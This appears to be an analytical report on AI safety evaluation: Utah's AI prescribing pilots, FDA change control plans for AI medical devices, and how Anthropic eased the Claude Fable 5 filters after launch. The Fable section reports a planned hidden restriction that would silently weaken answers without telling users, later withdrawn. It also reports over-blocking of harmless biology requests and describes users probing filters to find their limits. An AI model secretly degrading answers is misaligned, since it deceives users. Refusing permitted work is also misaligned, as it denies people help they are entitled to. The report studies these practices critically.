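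The next table shows how often a system with a given error rate would make no mistakes in each number of cases. The last column uses the total number of cases in Doctronic's first two phases under the original plan.

| True error rate | 100 cases | 250 cases | 500 cases | 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 8% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% |

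A 0.6% limit on wrong prescriptions may be good enough for acne cream. If 10,000 people used the system, the limit would allow up to 60 wrong prescriptions, most of which would probably cause irritated skin or no improvement. For a blood thinner, 60 wrong prescriptions could cause several serious bleeds.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study co-written by its chief executive. The AI produced no "clinical hallucinations", or invented medical claims, in the study's 500 urgent-care consultations. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The study compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians, but deciding whether to renew a prescription is a different task.

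### What 95% agreement proves

The state's 95% criterion is better than a count alone, but a small sample makes it unreliable. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run still has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100 cases, compared with about 7% in 400 cases. A good system can also fail by chance. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would miss the 95% mark in about one out of five samples of 100.

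Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. Two competent doctors may choose different creams for the same face, so a disagreement may be harmless. A busy doctor may also approve a bad recommendation because the AI has been right the last 50 times. In the state's version of the first stage, two physicians review each case, so the state could compare how often they agree with each other and how often they agree with the AI. If doctors agree with each other only 90% of the time, 95% agreement with the AI would look suspiciously high.

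The "no missed hard stops" condition may rest on very few cases, because the system can miss a hard stop only when a patient should trigger one. If 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the system catches all 10, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 26%. If it catches all 30 out of 30, the limit is still about 10%. The state could get a better estimate by testing the system on a few hundred invented patients who should be turned away, and it plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards. However, neither a test nor a reviewing physician will catch a patient who is pregnant and does not say so.

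Even so, these figures are much better than anything a company can learn by sampling the traffic that passes a misuse filter. In the first stage, a physician reviews every case, and wrong prescriptions occur often enough and are easy enough to spot that reviewers can expect to find some.

### What the stages do not cover

A serious reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients has a 95% chance of not appearing among the first 500. This matters fairly little for the acne drugs, since doctors have prescribed them for years and know their side effects. The uncertainty is about whether the AI prescribes them to the wrong people. But the physicians who review its prescriptions don't follow the patients afterward, so they may never hear about a reaction that starts three weeks later. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", so reporting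 depends on someone telling the company.

The patients may also change. People who sign up for an AI prescribing service in its first month may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later. If so, the early agreement rate will overstate how often physicians would agree with the AI about later patients, and physicians will be reviewing only a sample of cases by the time the harder ones arrive.

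A good record with one version of the AI is also weak evidence about the next version. The state lists events that send Nolla's pilot back to full review, but a model update is not one of them. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient, the new one might start with the loosest supervision even though no physician had checked its work. In the United States, medical device makers can get a plan for such updates cleared in advance.

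Sampling is also slow to reveal a problem. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check 10% of them, and the error rate rises to 1%, about ten patients a month get a wrong prescription, and there is a better than one-in-three chance that none of the ten is in the sample. The chance of missing the problem two months in a row is about one in eight. When physicians find an error, they still have to work out whether it is an isolated mistake or a sign that the system has become worse. Weekly samples would shorten the wait only if physicians checked more cases in total, or if the errors were so obvious that a single one would reveal the problem.

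Under the state's faster rule for the worst events, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This resembles a trial's boundary for harm because Nolla needs hundreds of good cases to loosen review, but one severe event is enough to tighten it. The Utah Office of AI Policy does not explain what must happen before the AI can resume. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic pause, although the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

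Nolla must also submit monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops and complaints. Outside auditors are supposed to check its decision logs. Their independence matters because Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. A clinical trial's data monitoring committee would exclude someone with both roles.

### Why start with acne and refills

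Utah runs pilots mainly to collect evidence before it decides whether to change the law permanently. It chose refills first because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. It is generally less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Acne creams suit this approach well because a patient who gets the wrong one can usually stop using it.

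The companies emphasise access to care. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, told ASCO AI in Oncology that AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the AI's questions about side effects and other medicines could be more thorough than what many patients get now. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. If that figure is even roughly right, delay also harms patients, and a plan that counts only the AI's errors will miss that harm. But Doctronic's plan has no comparison group, so the pilot cannot show whether its patients do better than people who wait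 for a doctor.

Starting with low-risk cases limits both the harm from mistakes and what the state can learn. A thousand successful acne prescriptions are weak evidence that an AI can safely manage heart disease. What counts as "low-risk" is also partly a matter of opinion. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that Doctronic's list includes antidepressants, hormones and anti-clotting drugs. The state has since removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients.

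Many doctors think the state has moved too fast. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board was concerned about how the state supervises the prescribing pilots, among other things, and it now has a working group that reviews proposals. The American Medical Association objects to the basic idea, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. It argues that the AI lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide on refills independently, and that AI should support physicians rather than replace them. More review at the start would not answer that objection, because the pilots are meant to end with the AI prescribing mostly by itself. Evidence that patients were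 no worse off might answer the part about context, but accountability depends on the law. Utah addresses it by requiring a licensed physician's name on every prescription, including those that no physician has read.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described a different problem to ASCO AI in Oncology. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot, saying the matter was outside its remit.

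## US medical-device law: changes approved before they are made

An AI device that reads scans or monitors patients usually improves when its maker retrains it on more data. But in the United States, the maker must generally apply to the FDA again before selling a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wanted to retrain its software every three months could face four applications a year. When Healthcare Dive reported on the FDA's final guidance about this problem, it described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time.

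Locking a device makes it easier to review, but it also preserves the device's faults. If a hospital monitor sounds too many false alarms, nurses have to put up with them until the maker files a new application and gets an answer.

A device maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the original device. The plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without applying again.

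### The law and the guidance

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later.

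The section also limits how far small changes can add up across products. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last without the FDA examining the total decline.

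The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The August reissue (FDA, 2025) recommends the same three parts. Like the earlier version, it also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application, and six example scenarios, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

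The guidance is only advice, and makers may propose other ways to satisfy the law. But once the FDA has accepted a plan, the maker has to follow it. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to do so, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

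### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve accuracy" would be too vague, but "raise sensitivity from 90% to 93% by retraining on new data from the same type of scanner" might be acceptable. The description also gives the expected frequency of updates, and must make clear whether they will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.

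For each change, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against stated pass marks, and release the update. The maker links every change on the list to a particular test, so a reviewer can see whether any change lacks one.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and together, because changes that are acceptable alone may be unacceptable in combination. For example, one update might make a monitor sound fewer alarms and another might let it work with a cheaper sensor, each lowering its sensitivity by 2 points. A maker that assessed them only separately would overlook the combined loss of 4 points.

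### An example: fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount. Sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes that set off the alarm, must also stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, but if the original caught 90% of episodes and the margin were 3 percentage points, the maker would have to show that the retrained version catches at least 87%.

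The maker collects new patient records and sets some aside for the test. The developers must not use these records to build the model. The test records should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the patients in them should resemble those the device will monitor.

Suppose the test set contains 2,000 unstable episodes. The retrained version catches 89% of them, and false alarms fall from four per patient per day to three. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at about 87.6%, so the new version passes. If it caught 89% of only 400 episodes, it would fail, as the new antibiotic did in the smaller trial.

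Out of 2,000 episodes, the original device would miss 200, the retrained one missed 220, and a device at the edge of the margin would miss 260. Nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, which could make up for some of the extra misses, but a test on stored records cannot measure this effect.

If the retrained version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The FDA allows another test if the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan itself, which might include a corrupted data file. The exception is reasonable, but the maker does the investigating, and retesting carries the same risk as taking extra looks at a trial's data. A version that really catches only 87% of episodes has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests on fresh data. Makers should explain how they will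 stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse, but the guidance does not cap the number of attempts.

The maker also cannot simply widen the margin to 5 points after a failure, because the FDA expects that a change to an accepted plan will generally need a new application.

If the new version passes, the maker releases it, updates the labelling with the new performance figures and tells users about the change. The maker should already have told them in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. The FDA also wants public summaries to describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, although makers can withhold trade secrets. A hospital could then compare an update with what the maker had promised.

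The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance after release. It asks whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but only "if applicable", so some plans may have none. This is a weakness, because a version that passed tests on stored records may still do badly in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the records.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose a maker compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of less than 3 percentage points of sensitivity. If each update lost 2 points, every update would pass given enough data, but five updates would lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because the total loss would be 4 points.

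### What needs a new application

A change needs a new review if the plan doesn't include it or if the maker doesn't follow the agreed protocol. The FDA gives examples of both.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more phones whose cameras meet the listed specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
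| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a listed group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting air around a collapsed lung |

Some of the excluded changes would probably be improvements. The monitor that learned to predict instability was just as sensitive as before, and many doctors would want the warning. But the plan contained no test for predictions, so nobody had agreed on what would count as a good prediction. A doctor who treats a patient because of a false prediction may also cause harm that a false alarm about the patient's current state would not.

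The ventilator example is stricter. The maker had listed the change but had to use a different reference standard, the method that determines the correct answer for each case. A maker free to choose its standard could pick the one that made its device look best, so the FDA wants to review the change even if the maker had an innocent reason.

Plans are for changes meant to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness within its existing intended use, and are generally unsuitable for giving it a new purpose. Very small changes do not belong in them either, because the maker can record those in its own quality system without asking the FDA.

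### Few makers use them

Most makers of AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. The researchers regard this as a "missed opportunity" to improve devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization*, a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes research on devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 that attributes the low uptake to "unidentified barriers".

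The rules may discourage makers from submitting a plan. A maker has to predict its future improvements while it is still trying to get the first version onto the market. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the maker cannot resolve, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so a company in a hurry has a reason to withdraw it. A maker without a plan also cannot be punished for departing from one. It can leave its device unchanged, or file a new application when an improvement seems worth the trouble.

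Low uptake leaves less experience from which to judge the plans, though it does not mean that they work badly. The number of plans also does not show whether devices that changed under them became safer. For AI companies, the more worrying lesson is that many firms may decline to commit themselves in advance even when the law rewards them for doing so.

### How to measure safety over time

Chakraborty (2026) objects in *Beyond P-Values* that FDA guidance "stops short of specifying" how manufacturers should measure safety and effectiveness over time. A device can pass a test at release and then perform worse because the patients it is used on change, and some common measures will not reveal the decline.

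One such measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. If the model halved every patient's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but doctors would badly underestimate the danger. They also need the model to be well calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually fall ill. If 32 fall ill, the calibration error for that group is 0.12.

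In a simulated 12-month deployment, Chakraborty held the AUC at about 0.83 while calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and the average harm among the worst 5% of failures rose from 0.08 to 0.28. Both measures crossed preset safety limits by month 6, which monitoring the AUC alone would have missed. The simulation illustrates how this can happen but cannot establish how often it does. Chakraborty also proposes tracking "regret", the total harm that the best possible decisions would have avoided, so that many small delays in treatment are noticed.

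Chakraborty cites FDA documents from 2021 and 2023, but the objection still applies to the agency's later guidance. In that guidance, the FDA asks makers how and how often they will monitor changes in safety, and lets them choose the measures.

The measures must suit the device. Calibration matters for software that reports a percentage risk, but a monitor that either sounds an alarm or stays silent may not report a probability to check. For ventilator software, how far the recommended settings vary may matter most. The FDA therefore expects the contents of plans to differ between devices and wants specific criteria "whenever possible".

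This is a good reason not to require the same measure for every device, but it doesn't justify letting a plan omit measures after release. The FDA could require every maker to choose a measure, set a limit, say how often it will check, and state what it will do if the device crosses the limit. The maker of the monitor and the maker of the ventilator software could still choose different measures.

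### When the underlying model changes

A plan assumes that the maker decides when its device changes. But if a maker builds a device on another company's language model, that company may update the model on its own schedule, and the device could change without the maker doing anything. Utah's prescribing pilot raised a similar question about what happens when a new model inherits the old one's good record.

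In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on this and related problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper suggests retesting a changed device with the tests it passed before release, and gives a predetermined plan as one way to organise this. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers obtain clearance, advises them to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version of a model and to receive notice of changes. It has also proposed repeating a device's tests every night to catch changes that a supplier does not announce.

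The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before release can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. The change may help good devices reach patients, but monitoring protects patients only if it detects important failures soon enough. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. She also argues that the FDA's paper skips the more basic question of how makers of generative AI devices should decide what their products must do before they set pass marks. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering a wide variety of advice.

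### What a chatbot company could copy

A company with a misuse filter could copy much of the monitor's plan without a new law. It could state that it will replace the filter only if the new one blocks significantly fewer harmless requests and its catch rate for harmful requests stays within a fixed margin of the original's. It could also keep the test set away from the filter's developers, record failed attempts, and publish the results when it makes a change.

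The defined intended use is harder to carry over to a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask it about almost anything. An intensive-care monitor receives known signals from a known kind of patient, so its maker can collect a representative test set. Even medical devices built on generative AI may accept open-ended inputs, give varying outputs and change through their prompts or guardrails, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

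Some users also try to defeat a filter, a problem that makers of heart monitors don't face with patients' hearts. The company can reduce both problems by writing a plan for the filter instead of the whole chatbot. "Block requests for help making biological weapons" is a much narrower job than "answer questions safely", and experts can write test requests for it. They would have to add new requests as users found new ways around the filter, and keep the old requests so that the company could still compare each new version of the filter with the original.

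The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale and can reject a margin that is too generous. It does not do this for ordinary chatbots, because it regulates medical devices, not generative AI in general. An AI company that writes its own plan, perhaps as part of its safety framework, also decides whether the plan is strict enough. It could ask outside experts to review the margin, but it would be free to ignore them unless it had agreed to follow their advice.

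A device maker that releases an update after a failed test risks losing the right to sell the device. An AI company that breaks its own rule may face criticism or perhaps a lawsuit, but the breach does not by itself make the chatbot illegal to sell. The company can also rewrite its rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, while the device maker would first need the FDA's agreement.

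## Claude Fable 5: restrictions eased in the three months after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. By 1 September it had loosened the filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic chose the tests and the timing as it went along, whereas a device maker with a cleared plan has to follow tests it agreed on with the FDA beforehand.

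### What Anthropic promised at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and offered Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in the app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

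In its launch announcement, Anthropic called these restrictions "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, so a biologist might still see a fallback in every session. A filter could block all of biology and leave 95% of sessions unaffected, as long as few sessions were about biology.

Anthropic wrote that it aimed to reduce false positives after launch and hoped to narrow the filters "as soon as possible". Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The article also reported that Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common.

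These statements indicated that the filters would be loosened but gave no measure, threshold or date for doing so. Anthropic could have kept its word by unblocking a handful of harmless questions a year later, and it set no limit on how many more harmful requests a looser filter might let through. The plan for the FDA's hypothetical intensive-care monitor settles both points in advance.

Anthropic came closest to giving a date on trusted access, when it announced that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to use the model without its biology and chemistry restrictions "in the coming weeks". Penn told Axios that a more standardised programme for vetted users had no clear timeline.

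Anthropic's safety framework did not provide a condition for easing the restrictions either. The framework sets a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added the broad biology filter even though its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that the model falls short of this threshold, a judgment that was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

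The company had some reason to worry. In one exercise, six teams with access to the model spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for the specialist knowledge they lacked. Six teams are too few to prove much, but a cautious company might reasonably act on such a result. However, if a company adds a filter while its model is still below the official threshold, it cannot later use that threshold to decide when to loosen the filter.

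### The restriction that users could not see

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help to people building frontier AI models, the most advanced kind, because it was concerned that the model might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. It said in the original system card that it would not tell users when this restriction applied. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, instead of using a fallback. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

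Without a notice, users would not have known to complain. A researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer about computer chips would probably have assumed that Fable 5 was bad at the subject. Outsiders could not have seen the misses or the false positives, so only Anthropic could have checked whether the 0.03% figure was right.

Researchers objected within a day. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed on 10 June to end the secrecy. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.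 Anthropic kept the restriction itself, partly because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips, though Willison would have preferred that the company remove it.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company wrote that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, "which takes time to get right". It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

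A malicious user who sees a notice knows that an attempt has failed, and after enough attempts may learn roughly where the filter stops. A developer can respond by blocking a wider range of requests, but that also affects harmless users. Secrecy would have protected this filter less than the argument suggests, though, because Anthropic had described it in a public document, and a suspicious user could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's.

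Honest notices may therefore have led to more blocked requests for some users. It is hard to tell how many, because the revised system card replaces the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

Complaints clearly determined the timing of this change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, writes that Anthropic fixed the mistake within 48 hours "after a massive negative reaction". No useful evidence about misuse could have arrived in two days. Complaints were a good guide in this case because people objected to being misled, which users can judge for themselves, but they are a poorer guide to how strict a biology filter should be.

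### Biology: 85% fewer fallbacks

Two days after that reversal, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. The biology filter stayed broad until 7 August.

In its August announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the overblocking as a running joke among users and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests set off the filters.

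Anthropic said the restrictions were strict because useful and dangerous biology often look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give such a person capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

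Anthropic took several weeks to build the new filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules, described harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still "generally" blocked harmful and dual-use research requests.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain a symptom or help with biology homework, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers and drug developers still could not use the model for much of their work.

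The 85% drop in biology fallbacks is good news for students and patients, but it does not measure whether the new filter misses more harmful requests. Suppose the launch filter produced 1,000 fallbacks a day, 950 for harmless requests and 50 for harmful or dual-use ones, and the new filter produces 150. The new filter might still catch all 50 of the requests it should and release 850 harmless ones. The drop would also be 85% if it caught only 40 and released 840 harmless requests along with 10 it should have stopped.

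Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for either filter. "Generally" could mean 99.9% or 90% of the time, and the difference matters a great deal when someone wants help with a biological weapon. Anthropic may well have measured the rate, since it verified the new classifier before releasing it, but outsiders have only the word "generally" to go on.

The announcement also leaves unclear how much of the gain came from a better classifier. Anthropic wrote that the classifier had gotten better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows a smaller safety margin. Only the miss rates before and after the change could show whether the better classifier made up for the smaller margin.

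In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in "biology-related fallbacks", but in September it wrote that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, a pharmacologist who asked only about toxicology might have seen no change. If such questions made up a large part of the fallbacks, the total would have fallen by less than 85%.

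Meanwhile, the fallback model had become more capable. Anthropic had promised in the June system card to send blocked requests in the app to the most recent Opus model, and by August blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A toxicologist whose request was blocked therefore got a better answer than she would have in June. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, so the change may have been safe. Still, a company that uses its latest model as the fallback loosens the restriction with every upgrade, and a rule that covered only the classifier would not apply to these changes.

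### Cybersecurity: 60% fewer interventions

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter on 1 September, when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average than under "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that phrase refers to the July filter, part of the reduction only reverses the tightening that came with the model's return.

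The new filter less often blocks defensive work, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Anthropic also changed the rules so that anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), run penetration tests (simulated attacks), or search compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

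Anthropic presents the whole 60% as a fall in false positives, but part of it comes from the change in rules. When it explained the July filter, Anthropic listed searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block on purpose, so blocking such a request was correct in July but would be a mistake in September. A company can always lower its false-positive rate by allowing more, so it should report separately how much of the fall came from a better classifier, which Anthropic's announcement does not do.

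Evidence does support the rule change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares what the models can do with their cybersecurity restrictions off. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, and everyone was already allowed to use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a vulnerability in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
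| Trials in which it wrote a full working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are about equally good at finding vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable 5.1 from doing so would have kept little from an attacker who could use Opus 5. The models differ greatly at writing exploits, and Anthropic kept that restriction. A sensible general condition for loosening would be that a company can allow a task once a model it already offers without the restriction does the task just as well. Anthropic did not state such a condition beforehand and does not give it as the reason for the change. The condition would also need a limit, because a company that had made the older model too permissive would otherwise repeat the mistake in each new one.

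Unlike the August announcement, the system card reports how well the new filter catches harmful requests. Anthropic measured the classifiers' recall, the share of harmful cyber examples they flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they reached the top of its scale. To test how often the classifiers block harmless work, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

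Anthropic therefore reported on both kinds of error, though its tests leave room for doubt. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 examples would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%. Anthropic also tested the filter on real requests to find vulnerabilities, taken from traffic its own monitoring tools had picked out. A request disguised well enough to escape those tools would not have been in the sample. The grading has a similar weakness, because a language model that labels requests harmful or harmless may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier it is helping to test.

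Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks. That was prudent, since a harmful request that gets past the filter can do more damage when the model is more capable. Two outside organisations tested the filter's resistance to attack, and Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

There is less evidence about actual harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models. This is reassuring about the launch filters, but Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period, and all the cases came before the cybersecurity filter was loosened. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

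On the same day as the cybersecurity change, Anthropic let some business customers keep their data out of its reach. In June it had required 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Under a new system, customers will store the data themselves while automated monitoring continues. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 with no data stored. Anthropic had good reasons to meet customers' demand for privacy, and its filters can still screen requests as they arrive. But storing less traffic while loosening a filter will make it harder for Anthropic to learn afterwards what the filter missed.

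### Access for life scientists

Professional biologists had to wait longer than students. Anthropic had promised access "in the coming weeks". Eleven weeks later, on 27 August, its *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had joined a programme Anthropic was setting up with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models for their professional work.

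Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with restrictions designed for research and development, while all the model's other restrictions stay in place. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry restrictions for participants entirely, but by September it was offering them a more permissive set.

In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to give access to more organisations in the US and abroad. By November, life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

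Vetting users may be the only good way to loosen restrictions on research that is hard to tell apart from weapons work, since a gene therapist and a weapon maker may send the same request. But a scientist's access then depends on how quickly Anthropic and the government can vet people, and a small laboratory abroad may wait much longer than a large American company.

### What set the timing

Because Anthropic had set no conditions at launch, outsiders have to infer why each change came when it did.

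| Change | Condition published beforehand | Published figure for misses | Likely reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden restriction becomes visible, 10 June | None | None | Complaints |
| Looser biology filter, 7 August | An aim to reduce false positives | None | New classifier was ready, after weeks of complaints |
| First life scientists admitted, announced 27 August | A rough date | None | Vetting and work with the US government |
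| Looser cybersecurity filter, 1 September | An aim to reduce false positives | Share of harmful test examples caught | New model, and pressure from customers |

Of these changes, the biology one is most plausibly based on evidence. Anthropic spent weeks on new rules and retraining, and checked the classifier before releasing it, rather than simply raising its threshold when people joked about it. Complaints may have made the work more urgent, but they probably did not determine the release date by themselves. Anthropic published no pass mark, however, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the classifier was ready on 7 August or whether Anthropic had decided that users had waited long enough.

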